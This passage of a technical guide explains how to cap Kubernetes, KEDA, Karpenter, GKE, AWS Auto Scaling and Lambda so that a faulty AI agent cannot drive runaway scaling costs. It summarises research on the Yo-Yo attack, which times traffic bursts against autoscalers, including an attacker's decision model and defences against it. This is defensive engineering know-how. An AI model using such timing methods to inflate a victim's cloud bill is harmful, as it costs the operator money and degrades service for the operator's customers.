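Two other KEDA settings can affect runaways. The fallback setting specifies how many replicas to run when KEDA repeatedly fails to read the queue, 6 in the documentation's example. One variant keeps the current number if that is higher, so after a runaway it would keep the extra replicas running. The other setting, scalingModifiers, combines several metrics in a formula and passes only the result to the HPA, which gets around the HPA's rule of using the largest result. The shop could write a formula that returns a low value whenever most searches fail, so that a long queue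 in front of a broken database no longer adds workers.

For work that runs to completion, KEDA can start a separate Kubernetes Job for each message or group of messages. According to KEDA's *ScaledJob specification*, the default maximum is again 100. At each check, KEDA divides the queue length by the target number of messages per job, caps the result at the maximum, and subtracts the jobs already running. With 1,000 messages, a target of 1 and 30 running jobs, it starts 70 more.

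Subtracting the running jobs makes this a cap on the total, but KEDA's custom strategy can weaken the cap by subtracting only a share of them. The example in the specification subtracts half. By KEDA's formula, if the queue stays long and the jobs take hours, the first check then starts 99 jobs, the second 50 and the third 25, and the total settles at 198 under a maximum of 100. A job can also run several pods in parallel, and KEDA counts jobs rather than pods, so 100 jobs with five pods each come to 500 pods. The maximum also applies only to jobs that KEDA creates, so it doesn't limit Jobs that the support agent creates directly through Kubernetes, as it did for the invoice searches at first.

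### The Yo-Yo attack

Most of what researchers know about driving an autoscaler to its maximum comes from work on attacks. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, attackers flood a website with requests, usually to take it down. The Yo-Yo attack, first published in *Yo-Yo Attack* (Sides, Bremler-Barr and Rosensweig, 2015), slows the service and costs the victim money, with less traffic than an ordinary flood. It alternates bursts of requests with pauses to exploit slow scale-down. The victim pays for idle machines during the pauses, and the service is slow at the start of each burst because those machines are gone. The common belief had been that autoscaling turned DDoS attacks into a purely financial problem, because the extra machines absorbed the traffic. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) demonstrated the Yo-Yo attack on Amazon's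 virtual machines.

In *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (2021), Ben David and Bremler-Barr tested whether containers, which start much faster than virtual machines, make Kubernetes immune to repeated bursts of load. They ran a simple web server on Google's Kubernetes service, starting with four machines that had room for three pods each. They added 20 times the normal load for ten minutes, paused for twenty, and repeated the cycle. Each burst drove the cluster up to 120 pods and 32 machines. After the burst ended, the pods stayed for another five minutes, and the machines stayed for ten minutes after the pods were gone.

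A constant attack of the same strength did more total economic damage, scoring 7 on the researchers' scale against 5 for the Yo-Yo attack. But it used three times as much traffic, so the Yo-Yo attack did more than twice as much damage per request. Against a group of virtual machines without Kubernetes, the Yo-Yo attack cost the victim about as much and slowed the service more. Fast containers therefore reduced the slowdown for customers but did little to lower the bill, because the victim pays for the machines.

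Ben David and Bremler-Barr also trained a program to detect the attack from response times, processor load and the numbers of pods and machines. It was about 94 percent accurate on a small set of experiments from their own test cluster. It needs data from at least three full cycles, so an attack with thirty-minute cycles would add charges for at least an hour and a half before the program could detect it.

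### An attacker who chooses the moment

Attacks at strictly regular intervals are easy to spot on a graph, so Chamberlain and colleagues asked what a more careful attacker would do if they could estimate how many replicas are running and attacked only when it was worthwhile.

They first modeled the choices of an application's owner as a Markov decision process, in which the best choice at each moment depends only on the current state. The state consists of the number of computing units running and the number of requests in the system. The owner can add a unit, remove one or do nothing. Running units costs money, and so do late requests, refused requests and, under some billing rules, switching a unit on or off. Solving the model gives the cheapest action for every state. The attacker, who knows the owner's policy, then solves a second model to decide in each state whether traffic would cost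 the owner more than it costs to send. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds to it.

The billing period had the largest effect on the owner's policy. With billing by actual use or by the minute, the cheapest policy removes units when traffic falls. With a minimum charge of an hour, it never removes any, because the owner has already paid for the hour and an idle unit might still be useful, and this helps the attacker. In a modeled cluster with up to 12 small units and an attack ten times as heavy as customer traffic, attacking became worthwhile at 11 running units under billing by actual use, and at 6 when switching on a unit carried a minimum charge. On a cluster of three large units with minimum charges, attacking was always worthwhile. On one with 64 small units, a large request queue and no minimum charge, it was worthwhile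 only when 63 units were running and the queue was almost full.

Chamberlain and colleagues ran their experiments on TeaStore, an imitation web shop with six components, hosted on a single powerful computer. Kubernetes scaled the components at 80 percent processor use. Each test lasted two hours, with only customer traffic in the first hour and an attacker added in the second. The attacker sent two-minute bursts at 5, 10 or 20 times the customer rate, but only when the number of units was falling and still at least five, just above the usual average of four. The table shows the number of units charged under the heaviest attack as a multiple of the number charged without an attack.

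| Customer traffic | Billed by the minute | Billed by the hour's peak | Billed by the hour's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In random bursts | 2.63 | 2.57 | 1.28 |
| Arriving at random | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Billing for average use over each hour smoothed out much of the attack's effect when customers also arrived in bursts. Few companies can choose this, since AWS and Google's Kubernetes service both bill machines by the second. The study's smaller differences deserve little weight. When customers arrived in bursts, usage peaked at 6 units under the weakest attack and 7 with no attack, which can only be chance variation in traffic.

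The study's best-known figure is a 3.6-fold fall in the attacker's efficiency when the attack becomes four times as heavy. Chamberlain and colleagues define efficiency as the number of extra units divided by both the strength of the attack and the share of time spent attacking. When customers arrived at random and billing was by the hour's peak, efficiency fell from 1.08 at five times the customer rate to 0.30 at twenty times. The heavier attack caused four extra units instead of two, so the victim paid more, but it needed about seven times the traffic because the attacker also attacked for longer. When customers came in bursts and billing was by the minute, the heavier attack was instead the more efficient one.

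Their countermeasure replaces the HPA's metric with a routine that has a 50 percent chance of reporting the true reading at each check. Otherwise, the HPA skips that round. The saving shrank as attacks grew. Charges were 90.4 percent of the standard HPA's with customer traffic alone, 92.5 percent with an attack at five times the customer rate and 98.4 percent at ten times. At twenty times, the random version cost about 1 percent more than the standard one. Under a continuous fault, random skipping only delays scaling. The HPA would take about three minutes instead of 90 seconds to go from one pod to 100.

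### What carries over to a faulty agent

An agent that calls the lookup service in bursts can do the same damage as a Yo-Yo attacker. A minimum charge also makes each short burst more expensive, whether an agent or an attacker causes it.

The attacker's reason to hold back doesn't carry over to a faulty agent. In the model, an attack is no longer worthwhile once the traffic costs more than the damage it does, which is why large clusters with exact billing looked fairly safe. A faulty agent doesn't weigh the two, and the shop pays for both the pods that answer the calls and the model that keeps making them. The shop therefore can't rely on the finding that heavier attacks are less efficient. But a faulty agent usually doesn't watch the number of replicas and time its bursts to keep it high, so it is likely to waste less per request than a skilled attacker would. It also doesn't try to look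 like a crowd of customers.

Defenses that try to identify hostile traffic need some adapting for agent workloads. *SPARK* (2026) criticizes earlier autoscaling work for not distinguishing legitimate from malicious requests, and combines KEDA with a network filter so that only legitimate traffic adds pods. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) sends suspicious requests to decoy pods that don't scale, and cuts the maximum number of real pods from 5 to 1 during an attack. An agent's requests, many of them useful, come from inside with valid credentials, so a filter trained on hostile scans would let them through.

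The shop has an easier way to separate them, because it controls the agent and can label every call the agent makes. It can run two Deployments of the invoice service, one for staff and customers and one for the agent, each with its own HPA. If the agent goes wrong, its Deployment stops growing at a maximum of perhaps ten pods, and the accounts department doesn't notice. Each Deployment has some spare capacity that the other can't use, but that seems worthwhile for a service that an agent calls all day.

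### Choosing the maximum

Legitimate traffic sets the lower bound for maxReplicas. If the shop's busiest day on record needed 22 invoice workers, a maximum of 30 leaves a margin of about a third.

The amount the shop can afford to lose to a fault sets one upper bound on the number of pods. To estimate that loss, the shop should multiply the maximum number of pods by the hourly cost of a busy pod and by the longest time a fault might run before anyone looks. Suppose a pod's share of its machine costs 5 cents an hour and its calls to the language model cost $2 an hour. A fault that starts on Friday evening and runs for 60 hours then costs $3,690 with a maximum of 30 pods, $12,300 with KEDA's default of 100, and $123,000 with 1,000. Machines account for only a small part of each figure, so someone who sets the maximum from the price of a virtual machine will set it much too high.

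The systems the pods depend on also limit how many pods are useful. If the invoice database accepts five searches a second and each worker spends four seconds on a search, 20 workers keep the database fully busy. A twenty-first would add cost without increasing the number of searches completed. A maximum of 30 is therefore too high, and if the busiest day needs 22 workers, the shop has to enlarge the database before it raises the maximum.

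A cap that is right in spring may be too low by December. The shop should get an alert whenever the HPA has been at its maximum for several minutes, since this means either a fault or real customers waiting. Someone then has to check which it is before raising the cap, because raising it by habit after every alert only delays the growth in pods that the cap is meant to limit.

### Choosing how fast to grow

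Growth settings change how quickly a runaway can grow, but not how far. Slowing it helps only if an alert or a person can act in the meantime.

For work that can wait, KEP-853 suggests a window on the way up as well. The HPA then uses the lowest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. If the calculations were 2, 3, 19, 10, 3 and 4, it stays at 2, and the short spike to 19 adds nothing. This stops bursts shorter than the window, including most Yo-Yo patterns that an agent would produce by accident. It doesn't stop a loop that keeps the queue long. The settings for the invoice workers might look like this:

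```yaml
apiVersion: autoscaling/v2
kind: HorizontalPodAutoscaler
metadata:
  name: invoice-workers
spec:
  scaleTargetRef:
    apiVersion: apps/v1
    kind: Deployment
    name: invoice-workers
  minReplicas: 2
  maxReplicas: 30
  metrics:
  - type: External
    external:
      metric:
        name: invoice_queue_length
      target:
        type: AverageValue
        averageValue: "5"
  behavior:
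    scaleUp:
      stabilizationWindowSeconds: 300
      policies:
      - type: Pods
        value: 4
        periodSeconds: 60
```

If a loop fills the queue at once, the HPA with these settings adds no workers for five minutes, then takes about six more minutes to reach 30. With the default settings, it could go from 2 to 30 workers in one minute.

The customer-facing agent shouldn't have the window, because on the day of the courier strike people would wait five minutes before the first extra pod started. A limit of four new pods a minute is a compromise. Going from 10 replicas to 30 then takes about four minutes after the first step, compared with 15 seconds by default. A shop that can't accept this delay can pay to keep two or three spare replicas running every day.

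When an HPA lists several growth policies, it follows the one that allows the largest change, unless the selectPolicy field is set to Min. Without that setting, adding "one pod every five minutes" to an existing "100 percent every 15 seconds" has no effect. The growth limits also depend on a record of recent changes that, under KEP-853, the controller keeps only in memory, so it may scale up again immediately after a restart. The maximum number of pods is part of the stored object and survives a restart.

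In an emergency, setting selectPolicy to Disabled for scaling up freezes the growth without removing any pod that is serving a customer.

### Many caps make a large total

Each HPA scales one Deployment, and Kubernetes doesn't add up their maximums. If the shop has twelve Deployments with a maximum of 30 pods each, together they can run up to 360 pods, which fill 90 machines at four pods each. If the shop uses KEDA and nobody has set a maximum, they can reach 1,200 pods on 300 machines. A company that gives each of 200 business customers a separate agent with a maximum of 5 pods can end up running 1,000 pods.

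The total number of pods usually stays far below the sum of the Deployments' maximums because the Deployments are busy at different times, but a fault can make them busy at the same time. The agents may share a prompt, a code library or a model, so one bad update reaches all of them within the hour. They also call one another. When the support agent sends too many requests, the lookup service scales up, then the invoice service behind it, and each HPA responds correctly to the load it measures. Lowering every maximum until the sum is affordable would leave each Deployment too small for its own busiest day.

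The shop also needs a shared limit. In Kubernetes, a ResourceQuota can cap the number of pods in a namespace, a named part of a cluster. It counts all pods, however they were created, including those from Jobs that the agent starts directly, which no HPA covers. If all twelve Deployments together have never needed more than 110 pods, a quota of 150 is enough, and it is less than half of the 360 that the separate maximums allow. But once the namespace is full, Kubernetes rejects new pods for every Deployment in it, so runaway invoice searches could keep the customer-facing agent from scaling up on the day of the strike. The background jobs should therefore have their own namespace with a smaller quota.

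## Capping the number of machines

The quota of 150 pods doesn't determine how many machines the shop pays for, because one pod may request a thirtieth of a machine and another a whole one. The cluster autoscaler adds nodes for pods that don't fit, based on these requests rather than actual use. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it also removes nodes based on requests.

### One changed line and forty machines

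Suppose forty workers check photos of damaged parcels for the support agent, taking the photos from a queue. Each worker requests 0.25 CPU. Each of the shop's machines has 8 CPUs, and Kubernetes' own programs leave 7.9 of them for pods. One machine therefore has room for 31 workers, and two machines hold all forty.

The workers seem slow, so someone asks a coding agent to speed them up. The agent changes one line of their configuration, from `cpu: 250m` (a quarter of a CPU) to `cpu: "4"`. Two workers now need 8 CPUs between them, slightly more than a machine can offer, so each worker needs its own machine.

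| CPU requested per pod | Pods per machine | Machines for 40 pods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 3.9 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 |

Adding machines doesn't speed up workers that are slow because they are waiting for a database. At 20 cents an hour per machine, running 40 machines instead of 2 for a 60-hour weekend costs $480 instead of $24. Requesting 3.9 CPUs per worker instead of 4 would have halved the cost, because two workers would have fit on each machine instead of one. Memory requests can have the same effect, since a worker that requests 20 GB on a 32 GB machine leaves no room for a second one, however little CPU it requests.

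The limits on the number of pods have no effect, since there are forty pods both before and after the edit. If the HPA had scaled the workers on CPU use, the edit would have reduced their number, because the HPA measures use as a share of the request. A worker that uses 0.2 CPU would drop from 80 percent to 5 percent. Queue length does not depend on the request. If the ResourceQuota also capped the total CPU that a namespace's pods request at 15 CPUs, Kubernetes would reject most of the new pods.

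The autoscaler in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google Cloud's managed Kubernetes service, adds machines quickly. It checks every 10 seconds for pods that have no machine to run on, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot cluster autoscaler not scaling up*. *About GKE cluster autoscaling* explains that it creates as many machines as it needs in parallel, up to the limits. It won't remove them while the forty workers exist, because no two workers fit on one machine.

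Requests that are too low cause the opposite problem. If each worker requests 0.25 CPU but uses 2, the two machines are overloaded, and the autoscaler adds no more because every pod has already been scheduled.

### A runaway with one pod

A node autoscaler can also keep adding machines for a single pod. Karpenter's *NodePools* gives an example involving taints, which are marks on a node that keep away pods that don't tolerate them. The recommended setup for Cilium, a networking program for clusters, puts a taint on each new node until Cilium has set up the network there. If the shop hasn't listed this temporary taint in Karpenter's configuration, Karpenter starts a node for a waiting pod, detects a taint the pod doesn't tolerate, and starts another node, where the same thing happens. A limit on pods can't stop this, because there is only one pod.

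### What each limit counts

Each autoscaler has its own limits, and most of them count something narrower than the whole cluster.

| Autoscaler | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Cluster Autoscaler | Maximum of a node group | Machines in that group |
| Kubernetes Cluster Autoscaler | `--max-nodes-total` | Machines in all groups |
| Kubernetes Cluster Autoscaler | `--cores-total`, `--memory-total` | Cores and memory in the cluster |
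| GKE | `--max-nodes` | Machines per zone in one node pool |
| GKE | `--total-max-nodes` | Machines in one node pool across all zones |
| GKE | Node auto-provisioning limits | CPU, memory and GPUs in the cluster |
| GKE | CapacityQuota | CPU, memory, GPUs or machines with certain labels |
| Karpenter | `limits` in a NodePool | CPU, memory, GPUs or machines in that NodePool |

A maximum on one group of machines can shift growth to another. The GKE autoscaler tries to expand the cheapest node pool (a group of machines) that suits the waiting pods. When that pool reaches its maximum, the autoscaler may expand a more expensive pool that can also run them. For this reason, the open-source Cluster Autoscaler has startup flags that limit totals across the whole cluster, which Kubernetes' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists. The limit on the number of machines is off by default. On GKE, Google runs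 the autoscaler and chooses its parameters, so a team that wants those flags would have to run the open-source version itself, without Google's support.

The autoscaler adds whole machines, so it stops when the next one would push the total number of cores over the cap. In an example from OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes product OpenShift, a cluster has 30 cores, a cap of 64 and machines of 8 cores each. The autoscaler can add four machines, for a total of 62 cores, but not a fifth, which would make 70. According to Red Hat (2026), the autoscaler counts only the capacity that pods can use, so the number of cores billed can slightly exceed the cap. If each 8-core machine counts as 7.9, a cap of 79 allows ten machines, and the shop pays for 80 cores.

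On GKE, `--max-nodes` applies to each zone, one of the separate locations within a region. Google Cloud's example sets it to 4 for a pool in three zones, so the pool can reach 12 machines. Someone who entered 10 to contain the photo workers in those three zones would get a cap of 30. `--total-max-nodes` limits the total across all zones.

GKE can also create new node pools on its own, which makes a maximum on any existing pool less useful. The older way to allow this is cluster-wide node auto-provisioning, which requires the shop to set limits on total resources such as CPU and memory. Those limits also count pools that people created by hand. The newer way uses ComputeClasses, which are named descriptions of the machines a workload may use. Google Cloud's *About node pool auto-creation* recommends this method for most situations. From GKE version 1.33.3 on, it doesn't require cluster-wide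 limits, so a shop that follows the current advice can end up with automatic pools and no overall cap.

The CapacityQuota, available from GKE version 1.36.2, can fill this gap. The shop selects machines by label, for example all those of one ComputeClass, and limits their total CPU, memory, GPUs or number. GKE creates a new machine only if the resulting totals stay within every CapacityQuota that matches the machine and any cluster-wide limits.

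Karpenter has no limit by default, so only the cloud provider's quota stops it from adding machines. Each limit covers a single NodePool, Karpenter's equivalent of a node group, so five NodePools with limits of 100 CPUs each allow 500 in total. The current documentation also describes a limit on the number of nodes, but an earlier version mentioned it only for static NodePools, which keep a fixed number of machines whatever the pods request. The CPU limit is therefore the safer choice for older installations. A static NodePool is also a simple cap for background jobs that can wait, though the shop pays for its machines even when there is no work.

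On GKE, giving background jobs a priority below −10 also stops them from adding machines, because the autoscaler adds no nodes for such pods. If the invoice searches have a priority of −11, they run in whatever space the other pods leave free and wait when there is none.

### Virtual machines without Kubernetes

Some of the shop's older services run directly on virtual machines. One prints return labels, and the support agent calls it whenever a customer sends something back. On AWS, the shop would put these machines in an Auto Scaling group with a minimum, a maximum and a desired capacity. The desired capacity is the current target for the number of machines, and the autoscaler adjusts it between the minimum and the maximum. According to AWS's *Set scaling limits for your Auto Scaling group*, the maximum also applies when a person or a schedule changes the desired capacity.

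When someone creates a group in the console and enters a desired capacity above the maximum, the console automatically raises the maximum to match, according to AWS's *Create mixed instances group using attribute-based instance type selection*. Typing 100 instead of 10 for the desired capacity would therefore raise the maximum too.

AWS recommends target tracking, which it compares to a thermostat. The shop chooses a target, such as 50 percent average processor use, and the group adds machines above it and removes them below it. As with the HPA, this only works if the metric falls when the group grows. AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* advises choosing a metric that halves when the group doubles. Messages per machine can meet this requirement, unlike the total number of messages in a queue. If several policies apply at once, AWS uses the one that calls for the largest group,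 so a second policy cannot keep the group smaller than the first one calls for.

A virtual machine takes a while to start, and the warm-up period keeps the group from overreacting in the meantime. AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025) describes two rules for it:

- The group leaves a new machine out of the average until its warm-up has ended.
- When it calculates whether to grow again, it counts the machines that are still warming up as capacity it already has.

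Suppose ten machines run at 100 percent with a target of 50, and the group adds ten more with a warm-up of five minutes. During the warm-up, the first ten still run at 100 percent. That load requires twenty machines, which the group already has, so it adds no more. If a fault then keeps all twenty at 100 percent, the group doubles again once the warm-up ends. It would grow from 10 to 100 machines in about a quarter of an hour, compared with about a minute under the HPA's defaults. The slower growth gives the shop time to react to an alert, but the warm-up also slows recovery, because the group removes no machines while new ones are warming up. A fault that keeps triggering small additions can therefore keep the group at its largest size.

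Google Cloud's managed instance groups work in much the same way. The maximum is the only flag that Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instance-groups managed set-autoscaling* lists as required. Google calls the warm-up the initialization period, and Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* describes a similar delay in adding machines. Google Cloud treats the number of machines in a schedule as a minimum, so a schedule left over from last December's sale would keep the group large every day it runs, even with no traffic.

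GKE nodes belong to managed instance groups, which have their own autoscaler. Google Cloud warns against turning it on for these nodes because it would conflict with GKE's autoscaler.

A maximum on either kind of group limits how many machines run at once, but not how many the group starts in a day. If a faulty release makes machines fail their health checks every five minutes, an AWS group of five starts 1,440 replacements a day. The charge for machines stays close to that of five running continuously. But if each new machine begins by sending its unfinished tasks to a language model, the shop pays for those calls 1,440 times a day.

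### When there are more machines than the maximum

The providers sometimes let a group exceed its maximum on purpose, usually to start a replacement before stopping the old machine. At other times, the group exceeds its maximum because they check the limit too early. Both are more likely to matter when a runaway workload keeps the group at its maximum.

| Cause | How far the number can go |
|---|---|
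| AWS rebalances a group between zones | 10 percent of the maximum above the limit |
| AWS replaces discounted machines that it may soon take back | 10 percent of the desired capacity above the limit |
| AWS replaces machines under a maintenance policy | 100 to 200 percent of the desired capacity, as set |
| AWS uses instance weights | Desired capacity plus the largest weight |
| Google Cloud updates an instance group | The target size plus the surge setting |
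| Karpenter adds machines very quickly | No stated bound |
| GKE applies a CapacityQuota | A "small margin", in rare cases |

AWS rebalances a group when a zone that had run out of machines recovers, spreading the group evenly across zones again. By default it launches the new machines before removing the old ones, as AWS's *Instance maintenance policy for Auto Scaling group* explains, so a label-printing group with a maximum of 50 can briefly have 55. AWS makes a similar allowance for Spot Instances, which it sells at a discount and can take back at short notice, because a group at its maximum would otherwise have no room to start the replacements, according to *Capacity Rebalancing in Auto Scaling to replace at-risk Spot Instances*.

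A maintenance policy can let a group exceed its maximum by much more. In AWS's example, a group with a desired capacity of 100 and a "maximum healthy percentage" of 120 may have 120 machines during a replacement, and the percentage can be set as high as 200. AWS defines the percentage relative to the desired capacity, so a group that a fault has already driven to its maximum of 100 could have 120 machines while the shop installs the repaired version. With the "terminate and launch" option, AWS stops old machines while it starts new ones. This avoids the excess but leaves fewer machines serving customers until the new ones are ready.

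On Google Cloud, the maxSurge setting limits how many extra machines a group can add during an update. These are billed like any others. By default, maxSurge is 1 for a group in one zone and equals the number of zones for a group spread over several. A group of 50 in three zones would therefore reach 53 by default, or 60 with a maxSurge of 20 percent.

Karpenter exceeds its limit for a different reason. It starts many machines in parallel, and its count of existing machines lags, so several launches can pass the check before any of them is counted. Google Cloud's *Configure granular resource limits* says the CapacityQuota isn't strict either, but that GKE counts machines that are still starting, which should keep the excess small. Only the autoscaler enforces a CapacityQuota, so someone who resizes a node pool by hand can exceed it, which AWS's maximum would not allow. None of these limits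 covers additional groups that an agent creates.

Because these checks happen before a launch, lowering a limit during a runaway stops growth but may leave the existing machines running. GKE doesn't remove machines to meet a CapacityQuota, and if a node pool is above its maximum, the autoscaler removes only the machines it can remove safely. Karpenter adds no machines until enough have gone. To get rid of the rest, the shop has to remove the pods or reduce their requests.

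Even an idle pod can keep a machine running, because the Cluster Autoscaler doesn't remove a node if it hosts a pod that no Deployment, Job or similar object manages. An agent might create such a pod for a quick test. Deleting the whole pool can be slow if autoscaling is still on, because GKE may create new machines for the pods it has just evicted and then delete those as well. Google Cloud advises turning autoscaling off first.

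### Counting cores instead of machines

A maximum of ten machines is a good cap if every machine has 8 CPUs. But an AWS group can be set up to use several sizes, and by default it counts each machine as one, whatever its size. AWS's *Configure an Auto Scaling group to use instance weights* lists five types that would suit the same application, with 8 to 96 virtual CPUs each. Ten machines could therefore have anywhere from 80 to 960 virtual CPUs without exceeding the group's maximum.

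Kubernetes clusters have the same problem when the autoscaler chooses the machine size. As a GKE cluster grows, automatic pool creation prefers larger machines, so each machine it adds may be bigger than the last. If Karpenter may use machines with 32 CPUs, seven of the oversized photo workers fit on each, so all forty fit on six machines. The shop would then pay for 192 CPUs instead of 16 without reaching a maximum of ten machines. A cap of 64 CPUs would stop the growth at two machines.

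The shop can set DesiredCapacityType to make an AWS group count virtual CPUs or memory instead of machines. It can also assign a weight to each type of machine, but then the last machine launched may push the group over its maximum. In AWS's example, a group with a maximum of 12 units has 10 and needs more, so AWS launches a machine with a weight of 6, which brings the total to 16. The hard limit is therefore the maximum plus the weight of the largest machine. If the weights are CPU counts and the maximum is 80, the hard limit is 176 CPUs when the largest machine has 96 CPUs, and 96 when it has 16. The shop therefore needs to limit the size of individual machines as well as the total.

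Changing the group's unit from machines to CPUs can also weaken a price safeguard. When the shop lets AWS choose machines by their attributes, AWS by default excludes types that cost over 20 percent more than the cheapest suitable one. This keeps out most very large machines when the group's size is measured in machines. But if the size is measured in CPUs, AWS compares the price per CPU, so it allows a machine twelve times as large at twelve times the price. When changing the unit, the shop should also set the maximum number of CPUs per machine, which is a separate attribute.

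In Karpenter, a pool for the agent's background jobs, including the photo workers, might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: karpenter.sh/v1
kind: NodePool
metadata:
  name: agent-jobs
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      nodeClassRef:
        group: karpenter.k8s.aws
        kind: EC2NodeClass
        name: default
      taints:
      - key: shop.example/agent-jobs
        effect: NoSchedule
      requirements:
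      - key: karpenter.k8s.aws/instance-category
        operator: In
        values: ["c", "m"]
      - key: karpenter.k8s.aws/instance-cpu
        operator: In
        values: ["4", "8"]
  limits:
    cpu: "64"
    memory: 256Gi
```

The taint keeps other pods out of this pool. The jobs also need a node selector that keeps them in it, or they may make another pool grow. If Karpenter exceeds the limit, each extra machine adds at most 8 CPUs. At 20 cents an hour for 8 CPUs, a weekend at the limit costs $96, plus the cost of the jobs' model calls.

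Cores still only approximate cost. A machine with GPUs can cost many times as much as one with the same number of cores and no GPU, so GPUs need their own limit. The example avoids GPU machines by allowing only the "c" and "m" families. On GKE, a CapacityQuota can cap the number of GPUs of one type.

The shop can base the cap for the whole cluster on its quota of 150 pods. At four pods per machine, they need 38 machines, or 304 CPUs. A cap somewhat above that leaves room for all the pods when their requests are normal, but limits how many machines the cluster adds if an edit makes those requests much larger. Pods that don't fit under the cap stay in the Pending state until there is room. This would do little harm to the photo workers, because a Deployment by default keeps at least three quarters of its pods available while it replaces them, so most of the old workers would keep running. As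 with the pod quota, the agent's jobs need a smaller cap of their own, or they could keep the checkout's pods waiting.

The shop should then test the cap, since a CapacityQuota that contains a mistake can sit in the cluster without limiting anything. GKE enforces a CapacityQuota only once the "valid" condition in its status is True. Google Cloud's test sets a cap of 8 CPUs and creates 16 pods that request half a CPU each. The pods request all 8 CPUs and the machines need some CPU for themselves, so if all 16 pods are running after about two minutes, the cap isn't working. Some should still be Pending, with a message that names the CapacityQuota.

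## Capping serverless concurrency

The order lookup runs as a Lambda function on AWS's own machines, so the caps on pods and nodes don't apply to it. The shop can cap the function's concurrency instead.

AWS now sells three products under the Lambda name. Event Functions are functions like the order lookup. Web Functions run ordinary web servers, and one environment can handle many requests at once. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that a customer's own program starts and stops. AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists separate limits for each.

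| Product | Default limit per account and region | Cap on a single workload |
|---|---|---|
| Event Functions | 1,000 requests at once | Reserved concurrency |
| Web Functions | 2,000 virtual CPUs, enough for 1,000 environments | Maximum environments, not set by default |
| MicroVMs | 400 GB of configured memory (1,024 GB in four regions) | Left to the customer's program |

One region can run 1,000 Event Function environments, 1,000 Web Function environments and 200 default-size MicroVMs at the same time, and a second region can run the same number. New accounts start with lower limits. A cap on the lookup function does not limit how many MicroVMs an agent can start.

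### One function can use up the pool

Lambda lets each function add at most 1,000 environments every 10 seconds. This doesn't protect the default pool, because a single function can fill it in that time. According to AWS's *Lambda scaling behavior*, the limit applies to each function separately. If the shop's pool has grown to 10,000, one runaway function needs about a minute and a half to fill it, but ten functions that share a bug can fill it within ten seconds.

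Suppose the lookup now includes the 12-second model call and takes 12.2 seconds. On the day of the courier strike, the agent sends 100 lookups a second, which need 1,220 environments. The checkout needs another 150 and the shop's other functions need 40, for a total of 1,410, but the pool has only 1,000. When the pool is full, Lambda rejects new requests for any function, so about 29 percent of both payments and lookups fail.

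Reserving part of the pool for one function prevents this. AWS calls the setting reserved concurrency and doesn't charge for it. The reservation is also a cap, so the shop can apply it to the function it wants to protect or to the one it wants to limit. The table shows the results on the day of the strike, excluding retries.

| Setting | Lookups that fail | Payments that fail | Other requests that fail |
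|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reserved | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 200 reserved for the checkout | 37% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 reserved for the lookup | 84% | 0% | 0% |

If the shop reserves concurrency only for the checkout, its other functions remain unprotected. A reservation for the lookup protects every other function, including any added later, but most customers who ask about a parcel get an error. The shop could do both, with a larger share for the lookup.

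Reservations use up the pool even when the functions are idle. In an example from AWS, two important functions each have 400 concurrent executions reserved, which leaves 200 for all the others. One of the two reaches its limit and starts rejecting requests while other capacity in the account is unused. Later, the other functions use up their 200 while the two important ones still have spare capacity. A team with forty functions can't reserve a comfortable amount for each, so it makes sense to start with reservations for the functions that an agent calls.

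A cap set before the change would also have exposed it. At the original 0.2 seconds, even 100 lookups a second need only 20 environments, so a cap of 100 would have seemed generous. With the new model call and an ordinary 50 lookups a second, the function would need 610 environments, and 84 percent of lookups would fail soon after the release. The developer would learn of the mistake the same morning, as on the fixed machines Jones described, instead of discovering it in the bill.

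### What happens to the refused requests

A program that calls a function synchronously waits for the result, and gets error 429 if Lambda rejects the call. An asynchronous caller doesn't wait, so Lambda keeps the event until there is capacity to process it. AWS says that functions called asynchronously can absorb reasonable bursts for about 15 to 30 minutes before Lambda rejects new events. S3 may keep retrying its rejected events for 24 hours. For changes to a DynamoDB table, Lambda retries until the function succeeds or the data expires after a day.

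Capping an asynchronous function therefore leaves a backlog, as throttling a queue does, and the function may keep running at its cap for hours after someone fixes the loop.

Asynchronous calls are also exempt from Lambda's limit of ten requests a second for each unit of concurrency. AWS limits them only by concurrency. If an agent calls a 20-millisecond function asynchronously, 100 environments can run it 5,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 times a second for synchronous calls.

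Many functions sit behind API Gateway, an AWS service that receives requests from the internet and passes them to the function. By default it accepts 10,000 requests a second, which may be far more than the function's concurrency allows. AWS suggests requesting a higher concurrency quota to match the expected traffic. For a workload meant to stay capped, the shop should lower the gateway's limit instead.

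### Provisioned concurrency is not a cap

Lambda's similarly named provisioned concurrency setting keeps a chosen number of environments started and ready, so that customers don't wait while Lambda sets one up. It doesn't change the maximum. In AWS's example, a function has 400 provisioned environments in an account with a pool of 1,000. When the 401st simultaneous request arrives, Lambda creates an ordinary environment from the remaining 600, and it can keep doing so until the pool is empty. To cap such a function, the shop has to add reserved concurrency. With 200 provisioned and 400 reserved, the function never handles more than 400 requests at once.

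AWS charges for provisioned environments as long as the setting is on, even if no requests arrive. Its examples use a price of $0.0000041667 per GB-second (one gigabyte of memory for one second). At 2 GB each, 400 environments cost $12 an hour, or $8,640 over 30 idle days. Anyone who enters 400 as a limit is charged this amount, but the setting does not cap the function.

The setting can save money because requests in provisioned environments cost $0.0000097222 per GB-second instead of the usual $0.0000166667. At these prices, it does so once the environments are busy more than 60 percent of the time. A coding agent asked to reduce costs might therefore turn it on, but the setting would lose money if traffic fell and use dropped below that level.

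### Functions that read from a queue

When a function takes its work from an SQS queue, Lambda fetches the messages and starts more copies of the function while messages remain. According to AWS's *Why isn't my Lambda function with an Amazon SQS event source optimally scaling?*, Lambda can add 300 copies a minute, up to 1,250 for a standard queue. The default pool holds only 1,000, so one queue full of looping messages can use all of it in less than four minutes.

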